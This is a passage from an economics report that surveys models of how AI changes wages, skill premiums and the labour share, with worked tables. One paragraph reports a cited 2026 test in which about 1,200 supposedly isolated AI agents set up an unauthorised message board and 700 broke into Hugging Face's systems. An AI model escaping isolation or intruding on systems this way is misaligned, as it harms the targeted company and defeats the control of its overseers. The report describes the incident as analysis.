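The later rise in the gap also depends on differences in judgment. In the formula that Agrawal and colleagues use, the gap falls and then rises even when everyone has equal judgment, but only because the effort of the least skilled workers can drop below zero. If effort stops at zero, a good enough tool makes skill irrelevant, and the gap among people with equal judgment closes and stays closed. Payoff judgment does not affect the rise they calculate, because in the equations they chose, the tool's help and the reduction in effort cancel exactly, leaving the chance of success unchanged.

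Agrawal and colleagues suggest that most studies of AI at work have found narrowing gaps because AI is still in the early phase, whereas computers have already reached the later one. This is possible, but a model that allows inequality to fall, rise or do one after the other is hard to refute with data on inequality alone. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure skill and judgment separately, which Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge is rare. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, also found that inequality fell and then rose as technology improved in many of the cases they modelled. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one set of equations, though it is still theoretical.

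### If AI also spots opportunities

In the model so far, only people spot opportunities. Agrawal and colleagues keep *g* the same with and without the tool, and mention only in a footnote that a tool might improve it. In the calculation below, which is this report's own extension of their model, AI looks for opportunities too.

If the two designers who spot opportunities 50% and 80% of the time, with *M* at 3, each work with an AI that spots one in 90% of rounds, the process stops only when both the AI and the designer miss. If their misses are unrelated, this happens in 5% of rounds for the weaker designer (10% × 50%) and 2% for the stronger one (10% × 20%), so their chances of continuing are 0.95 and 0.98. If the AI already spots everything that either designer would notice, both have a 0.9 chance. Between these cases, the AI might miss mostly difficult opportunities, of which the weaker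 designer notices 10% and the stronger one 20%.

| What AI does | Weaker designer with AI | Stronger designer with AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only carries out improvements | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Spots 90%, with unrelated misses | 57 | 147 | 90 |
| Spots 90%, and designers catch 10% and 20% of the rest | 30 | 34.5 | 4 |
| Spots 90%, including all that either designer would | 27 | 27 | 0 |

The AI is equally good at spotting opportunities in the last three rows, yet the gap ranges from zero to ten times what it was when AI only carried out improvements. The gap depends on whether people notice opportunities the AI misses. When they do, they keep the process from stopping, and the AI then finds many more improvements before it needs their help again. Better AI can therefore make human opportunity judgment more valuable, even when the AI spots most of the opportunities.

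Wage levels follow the same pattern. If the AI can run the process alone, it produces 27, so a firm would pay a designer at most what she adds to that. With unrelated misses, the designers add 30 and 120, still a ratio of four to one. In the last row they add nothing, so the firm has no reason to pay either of them for spotting opportunities, however good they are at it.

The figures of 57 and 147 assume long runs of improvements, averaging about 19 for the weaker designer and 49 for the stronger. If a chair has at most 20 improvements worth making, the totals fall to about 37 and 49, and the gap shrinks from 90 to 12. Human judgment is therefore worth most in work that can always be improved further.

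People may notice different things than AI does when they have information it lacks. A designer who has watched customers shift in the chair may see a problem that no drawing shows. If she and the AI both work from the drawings, she is less likely to add anything. We cannot tell from the model which case is more common, and the answer may change as AI gains access to more information about the world.

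Agrawal and colleagues argue that better tools may make full automation less attractive. They reason that developers must set an automated system's judgment in advance, so it spots only a fraction of the opportunities a person would. Suppose a system spots three-quarters as many as the stronger designer, or 60% instead of 80%. The process is then worth 1.5 × *M* rather than 4 × *M*, so automation is worthwhile only if each improvement earns about 2.7 times as much as it does with the designer. A better tool raises what the designer earns from each improvement, so the system must earn more to match her. But the argument holds only if the system never spots more than the person does, and if the advances that improve her tool do not improve the system equally. If an AI spotted 90% of opportunities, automation could be worthwhile even if each improvement earned less than it does with the designer.

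Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb drop this restriction in a later model, *Genius on Demand* (2025), which allows AI to create new knowledge. In the short run, the most brilliant people move to the questions furthest from what anyone already knows, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, routine workers may lose their jobs completely if AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

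### Which part of a job AI takes over

These models concern one kind of work at a time, but most jobs combine easy and difficult tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on pay depends on which of these it removes. They start with two occupations that computers changed in similar ways. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping tasks and were left mainly with problems that required training. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as calculating prices and were left mainly with counting and stocking shelves. Between 1980 and 2018, American pay and employment in the two occupations moved in opposite directions:

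| | Average hourly pay, after inflation | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

The explanation assumes that experts can do simple tasks but other people cannot do expert ones. It also assumes that each worker must do every task in her job that has not been automated. For example, professionals who travel must file their own expenses because only they know what each receipt was for. When a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When it takes over the expert tasks, more people can enter the job, which raises the newcomers' pay and lowers the experts' pay.

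Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field, such as "conduit" in an electrician's job. An increase of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with an 18% rise in wages. To check whether automation was responsible, they calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if its only change since 1977 had been the loss of its routine tasks. Relative wages rose in the jobs that would have become more expert and fell in the others.

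This is good evidence that the kind of task machines take over affects average pay. It is weaker evidence about what happens to any one person, because different people may have entered the job, and Autor and Thompson could not confidently separate this from changes in pay for the same people. Their measure also works badly for judgment. Descriptions of executives' work use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", which score as inexpert, and among managers, the jobs that scored higher on expertise paid less. Opportunity judgment consists largely of finding such improvements, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when machines learn to do it.

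In Autor and Thompson's model, an expert's pay rises as machines take over more of the simpler work, then drops suddenly when they can do the most expert part too. It falls to the wage for work that anyone can do, which stays above zero because every job in the model includes some simple tasks that machines never learn. For a designer, the last expert part may be opportunity judgment, the ability to find possible improvements. The model suggests that an AI that did her drawings and calculations would raise her pay, but she might have no warning before the next version could also find every improvement she could and her pay fell.

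At the level of whole professions, Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect that AI could reduce the value of most people's expertise while raising that of a few, or help more people with suitable training do valuable work in fields such as medicine and law. Past automation also left room for new kinds of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, found that such work creates new forms of expertise that earn a premium. A designer who lost her advantage in chairs might regain one in an occupation that does not yet exist, if people could learn the work before AI did.

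## Models of firms in which people and AI divide the work

The designers and doctors in these models each worked alone with a tool. Most people work in firms, where they pass difficult problems to colleagues. AI can take over the role of either the person who passes on a problem or the colleague who receives it. Which human abilities then earn a premium depends mainly on what remains scarce inside the firm.

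### Hard problems and the people who solve them

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe an economy in which people differ only in how much they know. Each worker takes on a task, such as handling a complaint or drafting a contract, and meets a problem of unpredictable difficulty. Someone with knowledge *z* can solve a share *z* of these problems, and each solved problem is worth 1. If she fails, she can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each question takes up a fraction *h* of the time that a whole task takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

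number of workers = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

If answering a question takes half as long as doing a task and workers can solve half their problems alone, one solver can support four workers. The most knowledgeable people become solvers because they can then apply what they know to several workers' problems.

Firms can also rent AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can take on tasks by itself and answer questions, while non-autonomous AI can only answer questions. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more AI time than people can use, and more tasks than people and AI together can handle. An autonomous agent that solves half its problems can earn 0.5 working alone, so renting one costs 0.5. A solver who knows 90% of the answers and supports four such agents raises the output of each from 0.5 to 0.9, so she earns 4 × 0.4, or 1.6.

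The table shows the results of their equations for a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, when *h* is one half and AI solves half of all problems.

| Problems a person can solve alone | Pay without AI | Pay with AI that only advises | Pay with autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.60 |
| All | 1.58 | 1.52 | 2.00 |

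AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most. Some AI time is idle, so advice costs nothing, and a person who knows nothing can keep all 0.5 of the output she produces with it. Autonomous AI competes with her for tasks. The best solvers also leave to supervise AI agents, so human workers have to ask people who know less. The most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI because they can lead teams of cheap AI workers.

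A more capable autonomous AI helps both the least and the most knowledgeable people. If it solves 85% of problems, a person who knows nothing earns about 0.43, more than she did without AI, because good advice has become cheap. Pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85 for someone who can also solve 85%. The person whose knowledge AI exactly matches always loses, so the losses shift to more knowledgeable people as AI improves. Ide and Talamàs find that even the most knowledgeable people lose if AI can solve every problem.

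Total pay rises when autonomous AI arrives, but the labour share falls. Each additional AI agent earns 0.5 for its owner and doesn't change human wages, so the owners' share keeps growing. If AI can only advise, some AI time goes unused, which keeps its price at zero. Workers then receive all the income, but the economy produces less. A rule that kept AI from working alone would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

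Most real systems fall between these extremes, and their autonomy differs by industry. In this model, knowledge means the ability to solve a problem once someone has encountered it, which is closer to payoff judgment than to initiative. The model also does not explain where tasks come from. It assumes there are always more than enough, so nobody can earn anything by finding one.

### Who prepares tasks for AI

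Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks what happens if AI time outgrows the supply of tasks. With AI that solves 80% of problems, his three cases look like this:

| Situation | What AI time earns per task | What a task is worth to its owner | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are plentiful | 0.8 | 0 | Everyone has work |
| AI time is plentiful and AI can work alone | 0 | 0.8 | Only people who know more than AI have work |
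| AI time is plentiful but each task needs a person | 0 | 0 | Workers receive all the income, and pay gaps shrink |

Garicano's example of the last row is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year AI was beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels when Garicano wrote. He attributes this to unusual cases and legal liability, which keep a person involved in every scan.

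The supply of tasks can also grow. Someone must turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, by specifying the job, supplying the right data, arranging to verify the result and making it safe to pay for. Garicano calls this the packaging cost, *C*. If *C* is less than what AI can produce from a task, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until AI time is scarce again. A task then sells for *C*, and AI time earns the rest of the value produced.

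With AI success at 0.8 and *C* at 0.3, AI time earns 0.5. Suppose a worker can solve 60% of problems alone and asks AI about the rest, which raises her success rate to 80%. Each question again takes half as long as a task. Her employer pays 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the AI's time (40% × ½ × 0.5), which leaves 0.4 for her. Her time has a price because each problem she solves herself saves AI time that someone else would pay for.

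If *C* is 0.9, nobody creates new tasks, because AI would produce only 0.8 from each. Once there is more AI time than the existing tasks can use, some of it sits idle and AI time earns nothing. The owner of a task can then charge 0.8 for it, since AI could produce that much alone. The worker and her AI adviser also produce 0.8, so nothing is left to pay her after the owner is paid. She and everyone else who knows less than the AI lose their jobs.

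Wages above zero may still be very low. If AI's success rate rose to 95%, creating tasks at a cost of 0.9 would be worthwhile again, but AI time would earn only 0.05, and people who knew less than the AI would earn no more than that.

In the model, entrepreneurs create tasks at a constant cost, but Garicano does not say who receives that money. It could go to people with initiative, since that work resembles what the bakery assistant did when she noticed demand for gluten-free bread and arranged to meet it. Any conclusion about their pay would be an inference from his model, not one of his results.

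If many people can package a task for 0.3, competition keeps the price at 0.3, which only covers their time and effort. If very few can, and AI time is plentiful, employers will bid the price up to 0.8 per task. The packagers then earn a scarcity rent of 0.5 per task, while less knowledgeable people lose their jobs, as they do when *C* is 0.9. If AI learns to package tasks for 0.1, AI time earns 0.7 and the worker in the example earns 0.56, but nobody can charge more than 0.1 for packaging. AI that packages tasks cheaply would support other people's wages but cut the wages of people who earned their living by initiative.

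An employee who packages tasks may not keep the proceeds. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025), a chapter written for the same volume as Garicano's, starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. AI can record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it can process much more of what it records. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Once the bakery's AI has learned from every conversation at the counter, the owner can find the next product without the assistant.

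### People who coordinate others

Packaging a task is of little use unless people and machines can then work on it together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, treat the ability to coordinate as separate from technical skill. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate their theory with an economy of 14 people:

| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
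|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm needs both coding and writing. Its technical level is the harmonic mean of its members' average skill in each, which stays close to the lower of the two averages, so a shortage of either skill lowers the level sharply. A coder working alone has a level of 1.8, while three coders and three writers together average 5 at each skill and reach a level of 5.

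Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. More people can divide the work more finely, but they also spend more time keeping track of one another. In the example, output per person peaks at a size of

1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1

which is six people when average coordination is 0.75. Adding a coordinator raises the average to 0.78 and the best size to seven.

On her own, a coordinator would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. But when she joins three coders and three writers, the firm's output rises from 82.7 to 91.0. By the same formulas, a seventh person with her technical skills but ordinary coordination skills would add only 2.6. In firms, coordinators earn 2.41, while coders and writers earn 4.15. A test of individual skill would rank coordinators last and fail to measure most of what they contribute.

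Imas and colleagues then calculate wages under each of four kinds of AI, assuming firms can run any number of identical AI copies at a cost of 1 each. A person who stays out of these firms gets 0.25. In the table, "specialists" are the coders and writers.

| Kind of AI | AI's technical skill | AI's coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Coordinators with work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
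| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI, equal to the average person working alone | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 1 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

Even average AI lowers wages, although human teams still outperform it and everyone keeps working. Firms can copy the AI freely, so output grows, the price of output falls by about a third, and people lose much of their scarcity rent.

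Supercompetent AI makes coordinators the best-paid people in the economy, so a forecast that coordination would become the most valuable human skill would be correct. But their wage, measured in units of the cost of one AI copy, would fall by four-fifths, to 0.48. AI also makes the firms' product about ten times cheaper, so this wage buys about 17 units of it, compared with 8 before, though much less of anything whose price does not fall.

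Her wage of 0.48 has two parts. Her technical skill is a twelfth of the AI's, so it earns her a twelfth of the cost of a copy, or about 0.08. She earns the other 0.39 or so by coordinating better than the AI does. (The parts add up to 0.48 before rounding.) If the AI matched her coordination, she would earn only about 0.08, less than the 0.25 she could get elsewhere, so she would leave.

When AI's coordination exceeds 1, each copy becomes more productive as the firm grows, at any size. In the limit, a single giant AI firm serves the large market. People keep working only in a niche market, where demand is too small for a giant firm to exploit its advantage. About one of the two coordinators still has work there if the AI is supercooperative, and neither does if it is superintelligent. All twelve specialists keep their jobs, but only because they accept wages low enough to compete with AI.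 Imas and colleagues do not say what would happen to the specialists if superintelligent AI improved further.

In another version, people can earn 1 outside these firms, so they are less willing to accept low pay. When AI gains technical skill, a firm that employs both people and AI replaces its specialists gradually. When AI gets better at coordinating instead, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until its coordination reaches about 0.85, and then all twelve lose them at once, so people would get little warning from employment figures. The jobs disappear when AI-only firms become cheaper than human firms, which happens while AI still coordinates less well than the human coordinators.

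Current AI seems to be well short of this. Imas and colleagues cite research by Cemri and others in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and an estimate by Ord implying that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%. They note that Ord's figure leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite a July 2026 security test in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up an unauthorised message board and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They treat this as a coordination failure, because the agents acted on false beliefs and neglected their assigned work. The incident also suggests that agents can organise in large numbers when they share a goal.

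The figures in the example are illustrative, and Imas and colleagues stress that they are not forecasts. Coordination also differs from initiative, since someone can be excellent at getting a team to pursue a goal that another person chose. But the way the model sets pay applies to other traits too. In the model, an employer pays for the ways a person is better than an AI copy, so the premium for any trait shrinks as AI catches up in it, even if everything else about the person stays scarce.

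### Checking what AI produces

Someone who directs AI also has to know whether its work is good. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the human capacity to check AI's work will become the main limit on useful output. They expect companies to be organised like a sandwich: people decide what they want, AI does it, and people check the result and take responsibility for it.

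Their model compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify it. The cost of verifying is

expert's wage × time until mistakes show up / expert's experience

Mistakes in a computer program can show up in milliseconds, but those in an investment may take years. An expert who approves an investment may spend only an hour on it, but she remains responsible until the outcome is known, and she charges for that risk. Cheaper computing reduces the cost of doing tasks much faster than the cost of checking them, so the amount of work AI can do grows faster than the amount people can afford to verify.

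Catalini and colleagues assume that unverified AI work produces no value and uses up resources, to the extent that AI has drifted from what people intended. This makes human checking look more essential than it may be, because unchecked work can still be right. Suppose a firm can pay an expert $20 to read each AI report and catch any serious error:

| Reports with a serious error | Cost of an error | Expected loss without a check | Is the $20 check worthwhile? |
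|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $25 | Yes |
| 1% | $500 | $5 | No |
| 1% | $5,000 | $50 | Yes |

More reliable AI makes human checking less valuable unless firms also give the AI more important work. Human checking can therefore be a substitute for better AI or a complement to it. The firm's decision to hire an expert also depends on who pays for mistakes. If customers bear the $5,000 loss and cannot sue, the firm has no reason to hire the expert.

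Catalini and colleagues allow for this last problem. They expect the best experts to gather in a few companies rich enough to guarantee the results of AI work, mainly in fields such as medicine and finance where mistakes are costly to those who make them. The number of experts can't grow as fast as the number of AI agents, so they would do most checking by sampling. The model therefore predicts that a small group could earn a large premium, but it barely addresses everyone else's wages.

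### AI that checks AI

A firm could also have AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that this would be cheap, but warn that it would create false confidence. The AI doing the checking may have the same gap in its training that caused the mistake.

Whether a person checks AI work better than a second AI can depend on how many blind spots the two AIs share. Suppose AI writes 1,000 reports and 50 contain a serious error. A checking AI that notices 90% of the errors would leave 5. If it shares most of the first AI's blind spots and notices only 20%, it would leave 40. A careful specialist who notices 80% would leave 10, which is worse than the first result but better than the second. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared errors is large, but they do not measure it.

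People can also make the same mistakes as an AI because they tend to believe it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a misleading chatbot accepted its wrong answers about four times in five. A reviewer who accepted errors at that rate would leave 40 in the reports, as many as the poor AI checker. Human review is worth paying for when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't or can concentrate well enough to work out the answer independently, but it adds little when the reviewer only reads the AI's reasoning and finds it plausible.

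Some work needs no expert review. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples, because their answers are much easier to confirm than to find. As AI developers build more tests that can confirm answers, human checking will become unnecessary in more fields. Someone may still have to decide whether a theorem was worth proving, but that is a judgment about goals and may require far fewer people.

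Legal responsibility is a more durable reason to involve people, but it may not create much work for them. A company can accept liability for a million AI decisions without anyone reading them, if it knows roughly how often they go wrong and has enough money to pay for the failures. Its income then goes mostly to the owners of that money, which lowers the labour share.

### Where future experts come from

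If human checking does stay valuable, firms will need a supply of people who can do it, and most experts learned by doing the simpler work that AI now takes over. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the missing junior loop. In the simplified version of their model,

change in experience = practice at work + simulated practice − *d* × existing experience

where *d* is the rate at which experience is lost as people forget, retire or fall out of date. Suppose a profession loses 10% of its experience a year. Practice of 0.5 a year then sustains a stock of 5. If AI takes over four-fifths of that practice, the stock gradually falls to 1. By their formula for verification, each check then costs five times as much at the same wage. The profession could keep its experience at 5 by adding 0.4 of simulated practice a year, or 0.8 if an hour of simulation teaches only half as much as an hour of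 real work.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models the same loss through apprenticeship. Novices work for an expert and, in exchange, learn from her what she could not write down. When AI lets senior people do more by themselves, they need less of the novices' labour and offer fewer entry-level jobs. Output can rise immediately while later generations know less, which slows long-run growth. An individual firm has little reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains at its own expense may leave for a competitor.

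When experts correct an AI's work, they also produce data that can help train it to replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. For example, a correction might earn an expert $200 but reduce the future earnings of 1,000 experts, including her, by $10 each. She makes the correction because she still gains $190, even though the group loses $10,000 in future earnings. If she refused, the firm could ask another expert.

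The shortage of trained people would at first raise the pay of those who already have experience. Newcomers would have to do much of their practice unpaid, which favours people with savings and people who can make themselves do difficult work that no employer requires. Self-directed attention could then become more valuable as a way into a profession, even if employers didn't pay for it directly. This is an inference, though it fits Yao's tentative finding that AI did not seem to slow the progress of programmers preparing for contests held without it.

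Simulation could make such practice much more widely available. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to provide realistic exercises that help people quickly find out what they are good at, and to shorten the time it takes to master it. But practice takes years to build skill, and the work may change in the meantime. For example, AI may become equally good at checking before someone who starts training as a checker today finishes.

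## Models in which AI can do all work

If AI could do every kind of work, people might still earn wages, and some might still earn more than others. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that under certain assumptions a person's wage would settle near or below the value of the computing power needed to replace her. Better AI would then erase the wage premium for a trait only if AI improved more at work where the trait helps than at other work. But wages would become a negligible share of total income, and could fall below the cost of living if AI and people competed for scarce land or energy.

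### Comparative advantage and growing compute

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He accepts that a job such as therapy may require a very large amount, since an AI might have to be available at any hour and know the patient perfectly to make up for not being human.

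He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. He suggests energy, logistics, science and decision-making as possible examples. Supplementary work, which he suggests may include hospitality, design and academic economics, can stay the same while the rest of the economy grows. He proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work.

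This seems to contradict comparative advantage, the principle behind many predictions that people will keep well-paid jobs. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example in which a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor would produce only $200. Employing the human doctor still makes sense, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

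Restrepo argues that such a division cannot last if compute keeps growing. Suppose each unit of output requires one unit of planning and one of building, and 100 people can each do one unit of either. AI needs 1 unit of compute to do a unit of building and 3 to do a unit of planning, so people have a comparative advantage in planning and AI has one in building. If people only plan and AI only builds, people can plan just 100 units, which limits output to 100. With 500 units of compute available, 400 would go unused. If AI uses all 500 to build 200 units and plan another 100, output doubles to 200.

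People still specialise in planning, but AI now does some of it too. Restrepo points out that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. When one side is much larger, it does both kinds of work and sets the relative price of the two.

### What sets the wage

Once AI does every kind of bottleneck work, a person is worth the compute she saves. In the example, another unit of output takes 4 units of compute, so a unit of compute is worth 0.25. A human planner saves 3 units and is therefore worth 0.75. Restrepo's general formula is

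*W* = *A* × compute-equivalent units

where *W* is the wage and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. The compute-equivalent units are the compute needed to reproduce what someone with a given skill does, measured at the most compute-heavy task she can do.

| Situation | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| AI can only build, 500 units of compute | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
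| AI can do both, 500 units | 200 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| AI can do both, 5,000 units | 1,325 | 0.75 | 5.7% |
| AI can do both, 50,000 units | 12,575 | 0.75 | 0.6% |

The wage stays positive because compute always has another use. A firm that replaced a planner with AI would use compute that could produce 0.75 of output elsewhere, so competing firms will pay a planner up to that amount. The labour share approaches zero because compute keeps growing while the work 100 people can do is limited.

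The economy is still far from this limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. A human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these figures, all existing computers together have the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, though AI may need much more or less compute than a brain to do the same job.

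*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that automation can lower the labour share while raising the average wage when the share starts above the level at which wages are highest. It reports that the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019.

Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, mainly because it would pay too little to be worth automating. Restrepo finds that people who do this work earn less than the formula gives, since firms would otherwise switch to AI.

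### Differences between people

Restrepo assumes that people with the same skill are equally productive. The calculations below are this report's own, and they extend his formula to cases where people with the same skill differ in productivity.

Suppose Rosa and Tom both do planning, and Rosa does 20% more of it. She saves 20% more compute, so she earns 20% more. If AI learns to plan with less compute, both may earn less, but Rosa still earns 20% more than Tom.

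The gap across skills depends on how much compute each kind of work takes. Suppose it takes 1 unit of compute to reproduce the work of a scheduler, who organises projects, and 3 units to reproduce that of a scout, who finds projects worth starting. Suppose also that *A* is 10. The last two rows of the table also depend on each task's share of all spending, which we assume is always a tenth.

| Change in AI | *A* | Scheduler's wage | Scout's wage |
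|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Every task needs half the compute | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Only finding projects gets cheaper, from 3 units to 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Only scheduling gets cheaper, from 1 unit to 0.5 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 32.2 |

In the second row, AI can replace each person with half as much compute, but each unit of compute also produces twice as much elsewhere. The two effects cancel, so neither wage changes. In the third row, the scout's premium disappears because AI has improved at her work but not at the scheduler's. In the fourth row, AI has also improved, but her premium grows.

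Several of Restrepo's assumptions affect how far these results apply to attention and initiative. Because the formula counts only the most compute-heavy task a person can do, a scheduler whose initiative also makes her a good scout earns 30, and getting better at scheduling would not raise her pay. If AI came to need very little compute to find projects, she would go back to scheduling.

The calculation for Rosa also assumes that she does the same work as Tom, only more of it. If she can solve problems that Tom never could, her work is a different task with its own compute requirement, which might be high. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, note that each addition of compute tends to improve AI's performance less than the last. If AI needed ten times the compute to match a slightly better human decision, that small advantage could earn a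 large premium.

The wages in the table stay constant only because the model holds technology fixed. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and the resulting technology multiplies the output of both compute and people. Restrepo emphasises that wages stop growing with output, but his equations for this version imply that they keep rising. For example, if doubling compute eventually doubles the level of technology, output quadruples and wages double. The scheduler then earns 20 and the scout 60, and the labour share halves.

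This helps explain a disagreement with the blog Noahpinion, which argues that the value of AI's best alternative use grows without limit as society gets richer, so pay for human work keeps rising. In Restrepo's basic model, additional compute goes to less valuable uses, and the value of each unit settles at a constant. His version with automated science is closer to the blog's prediction, because each unit of compute keeps producing more.

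### Whether workers gain on the way

Restrepo argues that total wages must end up at least as high as they were before AI. If they were lower, a group of people could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and raise the economy's output. In the planning example, people earn 0.50 without AI, 1.00 when AI can build but not plan, and 0.75 once it can do both. AI's learning to plan therefore benefits the economy but lowers people's earnings.

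Thompson and colleagues similarly doubt that workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated. They cite Autor and Thompson's evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job, and they warn that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers are no longer paid the value of what they add to output.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study this period in more detail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do everything people can.) Machines in their model take over tasks in order of complexity. Wages rise at first, because machines do the simpler tasks cheaply and people concentrate on the others. Eventually so few tasks are left that people are no longer scarce. Labour stays scarce only while

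capital per worker > share of tasks machines can do / share they cannot do

With ten units of capital per worker, this stops being true when machines can do 91% of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages fall by about 85% as that share rises from 83% to 91%, even though people are still needed for the remaining 9%.

Saving and investment can delay or reverse the fall by providing more capital. The result is a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

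| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, but never run out | Keep growing, with output rising about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink very quickly, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

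By their formulas, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5 after the collapse. It stays there in both AGI scenarios while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. People in this model would also earn 0.5 if there were no machines at all. The collapse is therefore compatible with Restrepo's claim that workers end up no worse off than before automation, even though they earn much less than they did at the start.

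*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as the tasks reserved for people shrink to nothing, if investment grows fast enough or AI makes the remaining workers productive enough. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can restart wage growth after a collapse. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, the importance of human tasks eventually hurts the people who do them, because the economy produces more of what only people can do, and this generates data from which AI learns to do it too.

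Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can do. Machines first overtake the less skilled workers, whose pay then falls to the low wage. If some tasks always remain beyond machines, the shrinking group of workers who can do them may earn more and more. As in Autor and Thompson's model, a worker's wage premium can be largest just before it disappears.

In one example, two economists can write equally complex papers, but one writes them twice as fast. If speed carries over to their next work, the faster one may keep her advantage after AI can write such papers. In another version, automation destroys the value of each worker's accumulated skill, so the most skilled workers lose the most. Attention and initiative seem more likely than knowledge of one field to carry over to new work, but neither model tests this.

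### Sudden and gradual change

How quickly premiums change depends on what limits AI. Restrepo finds that if compute is the constraint, firms automate a worker's simpler tasks first and she gradually moves to tasks that need more compute. Her wage dips during each move but never drops suddenly. If the constraint is knowing how to make AI do a task, firms automate the task as soon as someone finds out how. Workers whose tasks are still beyond AI can earn large temporary premiums, and those who lose their last such task always take a sudden pay cut.

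In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites data centre construction as an example of such premiums, with workers earning about 32% more than on other construction projects. Some of this difference may reflect the rush to build. Catalini and colleagues expect lasting premiums for work whose results nobody can measure, because AI developers cannot easily train systems to do it. They call these premiums precarious, because if someone found a way to measure the results, the price of the work would fall towards the cost of compute.

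Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will grow as fast as Restrepo assumes. They report that the performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but only 4% a year in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which most AI uses, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware.

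More efficient chips make compute cheaper for every task, whereas a better algorithm may help with one kind of work and not another. This difference matters for pay gaps. In the example of the scheduler and the scout, only uneven progress changed the ratio between their wages. AI taking over AI research could speed up both kinds of progress, so how quickly that happens also matters.

### Scarce land and energy

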